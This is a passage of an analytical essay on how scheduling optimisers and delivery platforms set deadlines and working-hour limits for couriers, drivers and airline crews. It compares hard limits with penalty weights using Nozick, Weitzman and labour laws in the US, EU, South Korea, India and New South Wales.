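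In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and to set more moderate targets. That protects riders from a deadline based on the fastest person in the city. Deadlines can still get shorter, though, because typical riders also try to finish early, which lowers the middle of the range of delivery times. Meituan said that autumn that it calculated four estimates for each order and used the longest. This protects riders better if at least one of the four doesn't depend on riders' recent speeds.

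Later research suggests that delivery estimates still work as targets. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese platforms. Customers could follow the courier's position on a map, and often took a stationary dot as a sign of laziness. Couriers knew this and sometimes chose a slower route because it would look right on the map.

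The researchers recruited a small sample through social media, and the interviews didn't measure working hours or accidents. But they revealed a consequence of resting that a delivery-time formula would leave out. A courier who stops for ten minutes loses ten minutes of income, and may also get a complaint if they stop while carrying a customer's dinner.

### Time pressure and risky riding

Crash statistics can't easily show whether deadlines make riders take risks, since riders who accept urgent orders may differ from those who don't. Shevtekar, Maurya and Sil (2026) avoided this problem in *Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions* by testing the same people under different deadlines. In a motorcycle simulator, 51 experienced male riders rode a 4.8-kilometre route with a 50 km/h speed limit. Each rode it three times in varying order, once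 with plenty of time, once with 90% of that time, and once with 80% of it, plus warnings that they might be too late.

Riders went 48% faster under the tightest deadline than with no time pressure. They also made risky turns at junctions 58% more often and braked suddenly 36% more often. Covering a route in 80% of the time requires an average speed only 25% higher, so the riders seem to have sped up more than they needed to. If couriers react the same way, a small cut in the time allowed could produce delivery records that appear to justify a larger cut.

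The size of the effect in real traffic is uncertain. The riders were students and graduates who imagined they were travelling to an exam, and a mistake in a simulator can't hurt anyone. Couriers have more practice with deadlines, but they also face them dozens of times a day and when they are tired. The tightest condition combined less time with urgent messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

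Shevtekar and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Pawar and others, in which drivers under time pressure pulled out into smaller gaps in traffic. Their estimated likelihood of a crash rose by 127% under low pressure and by 181% under high pressure. Most of the increase was already present under low pressure, which is a reason to doubt that a platform can make its deadlines safe just by avoiding the most extreme ones.

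### Ten-minute delivery in India

India's quick-commerce companies, including Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart, built their businesses on delivering groceries in about ten minutes. Gig workers' unions called strikes in December 2025 and demanded an end to the ten-minute promise, which they said endangered riders. In January 2026 the labour minister pressed the companies to stop advertising it, and Blinkit removed the ten-minute claim from its slogan.

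Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Blinkit's parent company, had argued that the speed came from having many small warehouses close to customers. By his account, staff packed an order in two and a half minutes, and the rider then covered less than two kilometres in about eight. Goyal also said that the riders' app had no countdown to the promised delivery time.

Two kilometres in eight minutes is only 15 km/h, so Goyal's figures do not imply that the average rider has to speed. But some orders are harder than average. If parking, security gates and stairs take three of the eight minutes, a rider has to average 24 km/h for a two-kilometre trip and 36 km/h for a three-kilometre trip. In heavy traffic or monsoon rain, a rider can't average that speed safely.

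A new slogan may also change little if riders are still paid per order. A rider who completes four orders an hour earns a third more in delivery fees than one who completes three, whether the company advertises delivery in ten minutes or thirty. The companies could show how much the deadline matters by publishing riders' speeds and crashes from before and after January 2026, since most other working conditions stayed the same.

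For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry. Interviewees described rigid targets that weren't adjusted for flooding or heat, and penalties for delays that workers couldn't control. The researchers also cite a survey in which 85% of gig workers said they worked more than eight hours a day, so ten-minute jobs can add up to very long days.

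### Hours spread across several apps

The obvious remedy for those long days is a limit on the hours that a courier can spend in the app. In 2025 Meituan began logging riders out after 12 hours of deliveries in a day. This is a hard constraint, and it protects a rider who works only for Meituan from a 15-hour day. For someone who uses several apps, the limit is much looser:

longest possible day = the sum of all the apps' limits, up to 24 hours

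Suppose that Olle delivers parcels for one company for eight hours and then food for another for six. If each app has a ten-hour limit, both will record him as within it, although he has worked for 14 hours. Neither optimiser has data on the other job, so the second will treat Olle as fully rested when he logs in. If it offers bonuses to couriers who have made few deliveries that day, it may even offer him one to keep working.

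Jae-seok's days off show that the same thing can happen within a single company's network. A limit on deliveries would not have covered the nights he spent supervising other drivers. Similarly, an app that counts only the time between accepting an order and delivering it will leave out the hours a courier spends waiting for orders.

Critics of South Korea's proposed limits on night work rely heavily on the argument that drivers would make up the lost income with a second job during the day and end up more tired. Talks on night delivery began in September 2025 but stalled, according to the 이데일리 editorial *소비자· 택배 기사 다 좋다는 새벽 배송, 왜 법으로 막나* (2026), and the ruling party turned to legislation. Its bill of August 2026 would limit night work to ten hours a day, 48 hours a week and three nights in a row, and would require extra pay for night deliveries. Logistics companies responded with the argument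 about second jobs, as 윤 (2026) reported in *여당, 결국 '새벽배송 제한' 추진… 업계 “현실 무시한 획일 규제” 반발*.

That could well happen, but it is an argument against counting hours separately for each company, and against cutting hours without raising pay. A driver who goes from 60 hours a week to 48 needs 25% more per hour to earn the same amount. Going from Oh's 69 hours to 48 would require 44% more. If every app had to check a shared record of each courier's hours before offering work, hours from a second job would count towards the limit. A full record would also give companies a detailed picture of a courier's working life, so apps should see only whether the courier has time left.

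Some of the other proposals are much stricter. Some of the bills would limit drivers to 12 nights a month. An academic quoted in *새벽배송 규제 땐 기사월급 94만원 감소* (윤, 2026) estimates that this would leave full-time night drivers with 22 to 28 hours a week. Twelve nights a month is about 2.8 a week, so the estimate is right for shifts of eight to ten hours. Few drivers could live on that without other work. The bills were still before the National Assembly in mid-November.

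On 29 November 2026 the government published a non-binding recommendation that nobody work more than three nights in a row, and that people who have worked two or more consecutive nights get at least 48 hours of rest. It covers warehouse staff (정, 2026, *정부, 연속 야간근무 3일 이하 권고⋯새벽배송 기사는 제외*) but not self-employed delivery drivers (최, 2026, *'새벽배송' 빠진 정부 야간노동 보호 권고…연속 3일 야간근무 금지·추가 휴가 등*). The labour ministry says it and the transport ministry will discuss separate measures for drivers.

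### Do couriers choose their hours?

Many drivers oppose the limits that are meant to protect them. In one survey, 86.5% of night workers wanted to keep or increase their current amount of night work (이데일리, *새벽배송 제한법 추진 속…야간 노동자 86.5% "업무 유지·확대 희망*, 2026). About 60% of the freight and parcel workers feared losing at least a million won a month (김, *야간근무 제한의 역설…화물·택배 60% "월 100만원 감소 우려*, 2026). Three workers' groups, including a union at Coupang, have called for the August bill to be reconsidered.

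The result was even clearer when an association of Coupang's delivery subcontractors surveyed 3,319 drivers: 95.9% opposed limits on their hours. *“일률적 제한 안 된다”…'새벽배송 제한법' 반발 일파만파* (윤, 2026) reports that if their income fell, 48.8% said they would take a second job and 51.2% said they would leave the trade. The association has an interest in the result. The two answers also add up to 100%, so the survey seems not to have offered drivers the option of accepting a lower income in return for more rest.

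These surveys are good evidence that drivers need the money and that a sudden cut in hours would hurt them, but weaker evidence that drivers want such long nights, because people answered based on what they now earn per parcel. Someone who needs to work 60 hours to pay the rent will oppose a 48-hour limit, but might gladly work 48 hours for the same income. Kumar and Narayanan found a similar mixture among gig workers in India, who valued flexible hours, though many had taken the work because they had few alternatives.

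Drivers may also misjudge the risk. Like Van Dongen's volunteers on short nights, they can sincerely report coping well with a schedule that makes a crash more likely.

Whether couriers choose their hours depends largely on what happens when they choose fewer. A driver who can turn down 50 parcels on a snowy night and keep the same zone, pay per parcel and future work has a real choice, and a flat limit would take some of it away. But Oh had to ask his outlet for a second day to mourn his father, and Jae-seok's outlet called drivers in on their days off. Coupang could use its own records to test how free its drivers are, by checking whether those who cut their hours or refuse extra parcels are more likely to lose their zones in the following months.

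## Should a bodily limit have a price?

Many couriers give up sleep because they need the money. A scheduler with a soft limit makes a similar trade, except that the company sets the price and keeps the gain while the driver loses the sleep. The argument against allowing this has four premises:

- Breaking a bodily limit can do severe harm that nobody can undo.
- The harm falls on someone other than the company whose costs the optimiser minimises.
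- Nobody knows the right penalty weight.
- An optimiser that searches many plans tends to find the ones for which the weight is too low.

The conclusion is that a bodily limit should be a hard constraint. All four premises are partly true, but ignorance and search cause problems for hard limits too.

### How well the premises hold up

Most breaches do no lasting damage. A driver who works an eleventh hour usually goes home, sleeps and recovers. Rarely, a breach leads to a crash that does irreversible harm, and a price can in principle include the risk of that. If an extra hour adds a one-in-a-million chance of a death, and the company counts a death as a €10 million loss, the penalty for the hour is €10, which would rarely stop a shift from running over.

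Someone who accepts that sum has no reason to forbid the eleventh hour. But irreversible harm also makes mistakes in the sum hard to correct. A planner who sets the penalty for late parcels too low will see parcels arrive late and raise the penalty the next week, whereas the first clear sign that the penalty for lost rest is too low may be a death.

The harm usually falls on someone else, but not always. The American owner-drivers who sped up to fit their work into the legal hours were risking their own lives as well as other people's. An airline also has reason to avoid exhausted pilots, since a crash could ruin it. Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is to make whoever causes it pay, so this premise could support a price if the company really pays it. A penalty weight in a solver isn't a payment, because no money changes hands, and Karin gets only her normal wage for her eleventh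 hour.

Not knowing the right weight is a weaker objection to pricing a limit than it seems, because setting the limit itself poses the same problem. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) points out that a planner needs exactly the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity. A planner who doesn't know whether Karin's eleventh hour does €20 or €200 of harm can't know whether her limit should be ten hours or eleven. It is more useful to compare the damage from a wrong limit with the damage from a wrong price.

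An optimiser can find loopholes in rules as well as in prices. The ten-hour cap on driving allowed the split day from 05:00 to 20:00, but it ruled out any plan that had Karin drive for 11 hours. If the limit has a price instead, the optimiser can exploit whatever the planner forgot to measure and can also exceed the limit on what the planner did measure.

### Charging the optimiser for tiring flights

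Airlines provide the strongest case for pricing. They first join flights into trips that start and end at the crew's home base, then assign those trips to individual crew members. Jeppesen's *Fatigue Risk Management System* (2024), a guide from the company that sells the Boeing Alertness Model, recommends adding predicted fatigue to the optimiser's costs at both steps. The optimiser then chooses a less tiring roster if it costs only a little more. An airline can also multiply the fatigue penalty for night landings and difficult airports, so that crews are most alert where a mistake would be most dangerous.

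Some airlines use a hard rule instead, such as a minimum predicted alertness at the start of the descent. Jeppesen compares relying on such a rule alone to trying to lose weight by giving up only cheesecake. Suppose an airline can choose between three rosters of 100 flights, and a roster's total risk is the sum of the risks of its flights.

| Roster | Predicted risk per flight | Total risk | Cost | Cost with €10 per unit of risk |
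|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 flights at 4, ten at 9 | 450 | €50,000 | €54,500 |
| B | 90 flights at 3, ten at 6 | 330 | €51,000 | €54,300 |
| C | 99 flights at 3, one at 12 | 309 | €51,000 | €54,090 |

A rule against any flight above 10 excludes roster C but allows both A and B, so the optimiser picks A, the cheaper of the two. With the price and no rule, it picks C, which has 31% less total risk than A but contains the most dangerous single flight in the table.

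Some hard rules can even increase fatigue. Jeppesen's *Fatigue Risk Management Strategies Every Airline Should Implement* gives the example of overly long layovers. Suppose a crew lands at 06:00 after a night flight and sleeps from 08:00 to 13:00. With 12 hours' rest, they can leave at 18:00, after five hours awake. A rule requiring 18 hours' rest would keep them until midnight, when they would have been awake for 11 hours unless they had napped, with the low point of the body clock still ahead. Shorter night duties can also increase fatigue, because an airline needs more of them to cover the same flights, and crews may have to work more nights in a row.

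Jeppesen suggests that airlines look for gaps in their rules by reversing the fatigue penalty, so that the optimiser searches for the most tiring roster the rules allow. Regulators and unions could use the same test before agreeing to a new rule.

An optimiser that penalises predicted fatigue will tend to produce rosters with less of it, but crews may not be any less tired. The validation studies of alertness models didn't test whether crews slept more after an airline introduced such a penalty, and Jeppesen's guide reports no before-and-after comparison. An independent team could run one by recording crews' sleep and reaction times on rosters that cost the same but were built with and without the penalty.

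The sellers promise productivity as well as safety. Jeppesen reports on its product page, *Fatigue Risk Management*, that more than 50 airlines use the model. The page opens with the line "You don't need to exhaust your crew to be efficient". In their 2017 slides, Müllern-Aspegren and colleagues offered airlines fewer and simpler rules and higher productivity through "Alternative Means of Compliance", in which a regulator accepts another method in place of its standard rule. They said that safety would stay the same or improve. An airline could therefore cite a lower fatigue score to justify longer duties, much as Amazon's researchers used other safety improvements to offset a faster pace.

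For now, the optimiser in Jeppesen's guide still has to satisfy the regulator's and the union's rules. The practice supports adding a price within a hard limit, but gives little reason to replace the limit with a price.

### Constraints that no gain can outweigh

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) distinguished treating a right as a goal from treating it as a *side constraint*. Someone with the goal of protecting a right tries to minimise total violations, even if this means committing one. A side constraint forbids them from committing any violation.

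A goal of minimising excess hours would support keeping Karin on for three extra hours to save two colleagues two extra hours each. If the limit is a side constraint, the firm may not keep any of them on past it, and has to leave some parcels behind. Nozick's reason for side constraints was that people lead separate lives. Karin would lose rest and get none of the rest her colleagues gained.

Nozick also imagined borrowing a tool on the condition that the borrower may use it in a certain way only if the gain exceeds a set amount. He wrote that the object is still a tool under that condition. A €50 penalty puts Karin in the same position, because the firm can use her eleventh hour whenever that hour is worth more than €50. In a footnote, Nozick considered giving violations an infinite negative weight, which he regarded as a "gimmicky" way to turn a constraint into a goal, and referred readers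 to a textbook on penalty functions.

This is weaker support for a legal limit on hours than it first appears. Nozick was a libertarian, and his constraints protect people from what others do to them without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that a boxer waives the right not to be hit by agreeing to the match. By the same reasoning, Karin could waive her ten-hour limit, and Nozick would probably have objected to a law that stopped her. He also left open whether a constraint may give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". A planner who adopts his structure still has to decide what to do when people need evacuating and the only rested pilot is a thousand kilometres away.

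Elsewhere in the book, Nozick allowed some violations without consent if the victim receives full compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this protection by a *liability rule*, as opposed to a *property rule*, under which the owner of a right can refuse. SAS owed a crew member a fixed payment when a late flight cut into their rest, which is close to a liability rule. A driver who can refuse an eleventh hour, whatever the firm offers, has a property rule.

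### If every shift carries some risk

An absolute ten-hour limit restricts the length of the shifts a planner can assign, so a nine-hour shift satisfies it despite carrying some risk. A common objection is that an absolute limit would forbid all work because no schedule is perfectly safe, but this would be true only of a ban on risk itself.

The objection is right that a limit contains an implicit price, since anyone who picks ten hours instead of nine has accepted some extra harm for the sake of more deliveries. But people make that trade once, before they know what the parcels will be worth on a particular day, and drivers can argue with them about it. With a penalty, the optimiser makes the trade again every day, and breaking the limit is most profitable in the busiest week of the year.

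### When a limit beats a price

Nozick's argument does not depend on how much harm an extra hour does. Weitzman approached the choice between a price and a limit as a matter of costs and benefits. If a planner knew everything, the two would produce the same result. In practice, the planner has to choose one before knowing how much an hour of work will be worth.

For Karin's shift, let *b* be how fast the harm from further work rises as the shift gets longer, and *c* how fast the firm's earnings from further work fall. Let σ be the standard deviation of those earnings from day to day. Weitzman's result then becomes:

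average advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

A price on extra hours works better than a fixed limit if, as a shift gets longer, hourly earnings fall faster than hourly harm rises. Otherwise, the limit works at least as well. Suppose that after ten hours on an average day, further work earns €50 an hour and does €50 of harm, so ten hours is the best shift length. Work earns €30 an hour more than average on half of the days and €30 less on the others. If each additional hour lowers the earnings rate by €10 and raises the harm rate by €30, the limit is better.

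A ten-hour limit gives ten hours every day. If the firm instead has to pay €50 for every hour Karin works, the best shift is 13 hours on a busy day and seven on a quiet one. The formula gives:

30² × (10 − 30) / (2 × 10²) = −€90

The price is therefore worse by €90 a day on average. If the harm rate rose by only €5 with each hour, the price would be better by €22.50.

Research on fatigue suggests that *b* is often large late in a shift, since accident risk climbs steeply by the twelfth hour. In heat, the danger can rise abruptly once the body can't cool itself. On the firm's side, *c* may be close to zero, because each parcel is worth about as much as the one before until the van is empty. Weitzman warned that a price works very badly in that case, since a small error in setting it leads to far too much or far too little output. Karin's shift, for example, jumped from 10 hours to 15 under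 the linear penalty.

A penalty suits some kinds of fatigue better. In Van Dongen's experiment, lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to excess hours awake, so a planner could reasonably penalise moderately short nights at a constant rate per excess hour, as long as something else prevents very short ones.

Two more of Weitzman's points favour a limit on shifts. First, a limit gains an advantage if the harm tends to be greatest when the work is most valuable, which is likely before Christmas, when drivers have already worked several long weeks. Second, drivers' hours aren't interchangeable, since Olle's seven-hour day doesn't make up for Karin's 13-hour one. Prices gain an advantage when there are many producers whose output is interchangeable, as with pollution, where a tonne less from one chimney makes up for a tonne more from another.

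The method has a large gap, though, because it values harm in money and adds it to the company's earnings without regard to who bears the harm. Someone persuaded by Nozick would object to that even where the formula favours a price.

### A fine at the day-care centre

Neither Nozick nor Weitzman considered how putting a price on a rule might affect managers' attitudes. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied a similar change at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four were the control group.

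| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Centres with the fine | Control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8 | 10 |
| Last four weeks, after the fine ended | 19 | 8 |

Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine and settled at about twice its original level. It did not fall when the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have worried that repeated lateness would have some unspecified consequence, then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was ten shekels. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The results fit both explanations.

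An optimiser has no sense of obligation to lose, so this effect would have to come from the people who run it. A dispatcher who thinks of ten hours as the rule may feel uneasy about keeping Karin on for an eleventh. If the screen shows a €50 charge for that hour, the dispatcher may feel that the firm has paid for it. The Haifa fines went to the centres' owners, not to the teachers who stayed late. A penalty in a solver is worse still for the driver, because nobody receives any money. The result after week 17 also suggests that restoring the hard limit might not restore dispatchers' old attitude to it, though the software would at least enforce the limit.

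Gneezy and Rustichini studied only ten day-care centres in one city, and late parents are very different from tired drivers. The fine was also less than a babysitter's hourly pay. They accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, so their study mainly shows the risk of setting a low price.

### Consent and extra pay

If Karin wants a 12-hour shift and the extra money, it seems patronising to refuse. Musikka gave the example of 99 people working at 80% of a normal load while one works at 200%. This looks different if the one doing double work agrees to it for enough money. Musikka suggested that each of the 99 might give up 5% of their salary, which would give that person almost five extra salaries. Everyone might prefer this to equal shares. SAS, however, paid no premium to the people who worked most.

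Jeppesen recommends giving crew requests more weight than the fatigue penalty, because the model predicts an average person's fatigue and leaves out things crew members know about themselves, such as their family circumstances and whether they prefer mornings. This is sensible when a pilot is choosing between two legal rosters, but it is a less convincing reason to exceed a limit, because people who are short of sleep often feel fine while their performance declines.

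A driver's consent to a higher risk of crashing also doesn't cover the cyclist in the next lane. And when some drivers choose 12-hour shifts, those who refuse may look unreliable and lose work, which can pressure them into working long shifts too. Both problems get worse as shifts get longer, which is a reason to let people choose their hours freely only up to a ceiling.

Payment in time suits the harm better than payment in money. In the scheme that Musikka tested at SAS, each stretch of working days earned time off in proportion to its heaviness points:

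hours off = points / 8

A stretch worth 400 points therefore earned 50 hours off. This replaced a rule that time off had to come in blocks of at least two whole calendar days. Unlike a bonus, rest reduces the fatigue from the heavy work, though it doesn't undo an accident.

### Who can check a priced rule

Workers can see from a roster whether anyone started before 06:00, but Musikka pointed out that they can't easily check a rule that allows early starts whenever the company saves enough. To check the saving, a union would have to know what the alternatives cost. A rule that lets the company start early if it pays the crew member ten kronor a minute is much easier to check, because the minutes are on the roster and the payment is on the payslip. Musikka thought such a bonus would be hard to introduce at SAS because it has traditionally paid fixed monthly salaries, and suggested extra free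 time instead.

Fatigue scores are harder to check than minutes or pay. A pilot can count hours of rest but can't recalculate an alertness model's prediction, let alone find out how much weight the optimiser gave it. Jeppesen acknowledges that some airlines add a minimum-alertness rule for transparency. But even a rule that everybody can check protects people only if the airline treats it as fixed. Jeppesen's guide says that, on the day of operation, "Only the regulatory flight and duty limits are sacred", while planners can discuss union rules with the crew and violate them if needed.

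### A ceiling with a price below it

The arguments so far suggest combining a firm ceiling with a penalty that rises towards it, as Musikka did for heaviness points at SAS.

Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) gives formal support for the rising penalty. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the best scheme combines a price with a squared penalty for departing from a target. If uncertainties are independent, the penalty should get steeper at the same rate as the harm. In the example above, the charge would be €50 an hour at ten hours and rise by €30 with each further hour. Karin would work ten hours and 45 minutes on busy days and nine hours and 15 minutes on quiet ones, which is about €11 a day better than a fixed ten hours.

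That result assumes that the planner knows how steeply the harm rises, so it gives no reason to add a ceiling. Suppose the planner sets the penalty to rise by €5 an hour when the true figure is €30. Karin then works 12 hours on busy days and eight on quiet ones, which is €20 a day worse than the fixed limit. An 11-hour ceiling reduces that loss to €5 a day. The ceiling would make no difference if the planner had set the penalty correctly, because the busy-day shift would end before 11 hours.

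A ceiling can increase total risk. In the airline example, using the price and the rule together leads to roster B, which has 330 units of risk, although C has only 309. If the predictions are right, the airline has accepted more total risk to avoid concentrating it on one crew. This is worth doing if Nozick was right about separate lives. It is also a reasonable precaution because alertness models predict individuals poorly, so the crew on the flight rated 12 may be in much more danger than predicted.

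The ceiling and the penalty can use different measures. The ceiling should use something a driver or pilot can count, such as hours on duty and hours of rest. The penalty can use an alertness model, because the ceiling limits the damage an error in the model can do. If a hard rule turns out to increase fatigue, as a required long layover might, the regulator can rewrite it after testing on real crews and still keep it hard.

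The arrangement can still fail if the ceiling is too high. A 14-hour ceiling with a weak penalty would allow many 13-hour shifts, and some people will be unsafe well before their thirteenth hour. Managers could also weaken the penalty gradually without changing the ceiling. To detect this, a company could publish each month how many shifts end within an hour of the ceiling. If the number rises every December, the penalty is too low for the busy season.

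## How laws set the limit

The delivery firm chose its own ten-hour cap and could change it at any time. A legal limit is harder to change, but not every law gives a number that a planner can type into the software. Some laws only require the work to be safe, and somebody has to turn that requirement into a specific limit before an optimiser can use it.

### Hours that a planner can count

Driving-hours rules suit an optimiser best because a planner can copy them in as hard constraints. The US figures below come from the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* by FMCSA, the federal truck safety agency, and the European figures come from Regulation 561/2006.

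| Lorry drivers | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a day | 11 hours, within 14 hours of starting work | 9 hours, or 10 twice a week |
| Daily rest | 10 hours | 11 hours, or 9 up to three times between weekly rests |
| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours' driving | 45 minutes after 4½ hours' driving |
| Longer periods | 60 hours on duty in 7 days or 70 in 8, reset by 34 hours off | 56 hours' driving in a week and 90 in two |

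An optimiser that maximised work under the US rules would find that 70 hours in eight days is a much looser limit than it looks. Suppose a driver works 14 hours a day, with 11 at the wheel and three loading, and takes ten hours off between shifts. The driver reaches 70 hours at the end of the fifth shift, 110 hours after starting. Taking 34 hours off then resets the count, so the pattern repeats every six days:

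70 × 7/6 = about 82 hours a week

The 30-minute break doesn't have to involve rest either, because loading counts as a break from driving.

The rules also let a driver's start time drift earlier with each shift. A driver who starts at 06:00 on Monday, drives for 11 hours with a half-hour break and rests for ten hours can start again at 03:30 on Tuesday. The third shift starts at 01:00 on Wednesday, and the fourth at 22:30 that evening. Every shift is legal, but by the fourth the driver is at the wheel all night. The European limits allow a similar drift.

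European limits are stricter over longer periods. A driver who drives 56 hours one week may drive only 34 the next, and a separate directive limits all work to 60 hours in any week and 48 on average. An optimiser would still put the 56-hour weeks where demand is highest.

Both sets of rules have exceptions. US drivers who meet bad weather or unusual traffic can drive for two more hours, but only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the conditions, so a planner can't enter 13 hours as the limit. The extra time means that a driver caught in snow doesn't have to speed to finish in time. According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *11 hour driving rule*, drivers in Alaska can drive for 15 hours, and drivers of some farm vehicles are exempt. European drivers can run over by an hour or two in exceptional circumstances to get home for their weekly rest, but must take the same amount of extra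 rest later.

FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) loosened several US limits. It let drivers who stay within 150 air-miles of base work 14-hour shifts under the short-haul exception, which frees them from keeping detailed logs. The 11-hour driving limit still applies to them, but inspectors will find it harder to check without those logs.

Most parcel vans are too light for either set of rules. The EU's cover goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and, since July 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys, so Karin's local routes would fall outside them. One European rule that would be worth extending to vans bars hauliers from paying drivers by distance, delivery speed or the amount they carry if this endangers road safety or encourages drivers to break the hours rules. American owner-drivers had that incentive when electronic logs cut their hours, and they began to speed.

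### A duty without a number

New South Wales has taken almost the opposite approach. Its 2026 amendment to the state's safety law covers "digital work systems", meaning online platforms, automation, AI and algorithms. Under the new section 21A, a business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that work allocated by such a system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* lists risks the business must consider, including excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics and surveillance. LSJ, the journal of the state's law society, calls the new duty Australia's first express duty of this kind.

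An optimiser can't use the words "reasonably practicable" as a constraint. The state's safety law tells businesses to weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, what they know about it and how they could reduce it. Only then may they consider cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In simplified form, a business must take a precaution unless:

cost of the precaution > D × harm it prevents

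D is greater than 1, but the law gives no figure for it. Suppose the two-driver firm could avoid the 15-hour day by spending €100 on a second van, preventing €40 of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the van. If D is 3, the firm has to send it, because the harm counts as 3 × €40 = €120, which is more than €100. The duty therefore still weighs cost against harm, but deliberately favours safety. The firm finds out whether it used the right D only if a case reaches court.

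The duty can also cover plans that a numerical limit allows. The split day from 05:00 to 20:00 met the ten-hour cap, but an easier plan cost the same, so the firm could hardly argue that avoiding the split day was impracticable.

Section 21A seems not to be in force yet. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for drafting guidelines have started. The rest can't start until at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. As of early December, the state doesn't appear to have announced a start date. The general duty to protect workers already covers risks from software, so the delay matters less than it might.

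The guidelines concern a new power for union officials. Officials with an entry permit can already inspect a system if they suspect a breach, but the Act will let them require the business to help, after at least 48 hours' notice. The law firm Pinsent Masons puts the maximum fine for a company that refuses at A$66,770. Without that help, an official might see the ten-hour limit in the delivery firm's software but miss the weak penalty for exceeding it.

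Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* reports that the minister responsible, Sophie Cotsis, told parliament that "managers are responsible for the human impact" of tasks they delegate to an algorithm. That impact may be hard to prove. Washington state relied on a general duty when it cited Amazon over the pace of work, and lost because the judge found too little evidence of a hazard. By contrast, an American lorry driver who drives for a twelfth hour has normally broken the legal driving limit, even if nobody can show that the extra hour was dangerous.

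### Limits on the target

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, regulates quotas in large warehouses. Employers must describe each quota in writing. They can't discipline workers for missing a quota that prevents compliance with safety laws or leaves too little time for meal breaks, rest breaks or using the toilet. Workers can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

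For an optimiser that sets the quota, the rule on breaks becomes:

quota ≤ (shift − breaks − time for toilet and walking) / time per item

A ten-hour shift leaves 520 minutes for work after an hour of breaks and 20 minutes for walking and using the toilet. At 12 seconds per item, the highest legal quota is 2,600 items. If the employer enters 10 seconds instead, it can set the quota at 3,120. The law protects the breaks, but safety law sets no general minimum time per item, so the optimiser can still raise the pace between them. To bring the quota down to the 1,940 picks that Amazon's Elderwand team proposed, the time per item would have to be about 16 seconds.

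A company can also rank workers against one another without stating a number. In June 2024 California's labour commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, mainly because it hadn't given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against their colleagues' performance. The commissioner considered this the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. If Amazon's reading prevailed, the law would not cover a quota that rises whenever staff speed up.

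There is little evidence on whether these laws reduce injuries. Amazon's national injury rate fell after 2021, but that figure includes states without a quota law. Researchers could compare each company's warehouses in states with and without a quota law, before and after the law took effect, much as Scott and his co-authors did for trucking firms.

### Rules for the software itself

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, regulates the systems that manage people who find work through apps. Article 12 forbids platforms from using automated systems "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their health, but it doesn't define undue pressure. Platforms must assess the risks of accidents and of ergonomic and psychological harm, and take preventive measures.

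Article 12 protects only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law deems to have one. A self-employed courier like Olle would first have to establish such a relationship. The directive makes this easier, because courts must presume employment if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

The transparency rules are more precise and also cover self-employed people. A platform must disclose the main parameters its system uses to make decisions and their "relative importance", so it should have to disclose a heavy weight on lateness. It must also tell people before making changes that affect their working conditions. If the delivery firm had been a platform, this notice requirement could have exposed a manager who quietly cut the penalty for long days.

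Other provisions restrict how a platform can measure fatigue. It can't use automated systems to process data on a person's psychological state, infer their state of health, or collect data when they aren't offering or doing platform work. An alertness model that used a courier's sleep tracker would probably break these rules, so a platform would have to rely on working hours. Couriers can ask a platform to send the data from their work directly to a third party. That could be the basis for a shared record of hours across several apps, although a courier who wanted to keep working could choose not to make the request.

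Member states had to put these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had done so in part. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

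The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed the necessary law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and Simet and Bacciarelli cite a fine on Spain of €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over a directive on work-life balance. At that rate, another year of delay costs about €7.2 million, a small expense for a national government.

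### When a fine works as a penalty weight

A fine on a company resembles a penalty in its software, except that the company pays only if it is caught. Suppose that Karin's ten-hour limit is law, inspectors catch 5% of breaches, and the fine is €1,000 for each hour over. The expected cost is €50 an hour, the same as the firm's linear penalty, and it fails in the same way. A company that cared only about money would obey the limit on a quiet day, when an hour is worth €30, but not before Christmas, when an hour is worth €120. To prevent this, the fine has to satisfy:

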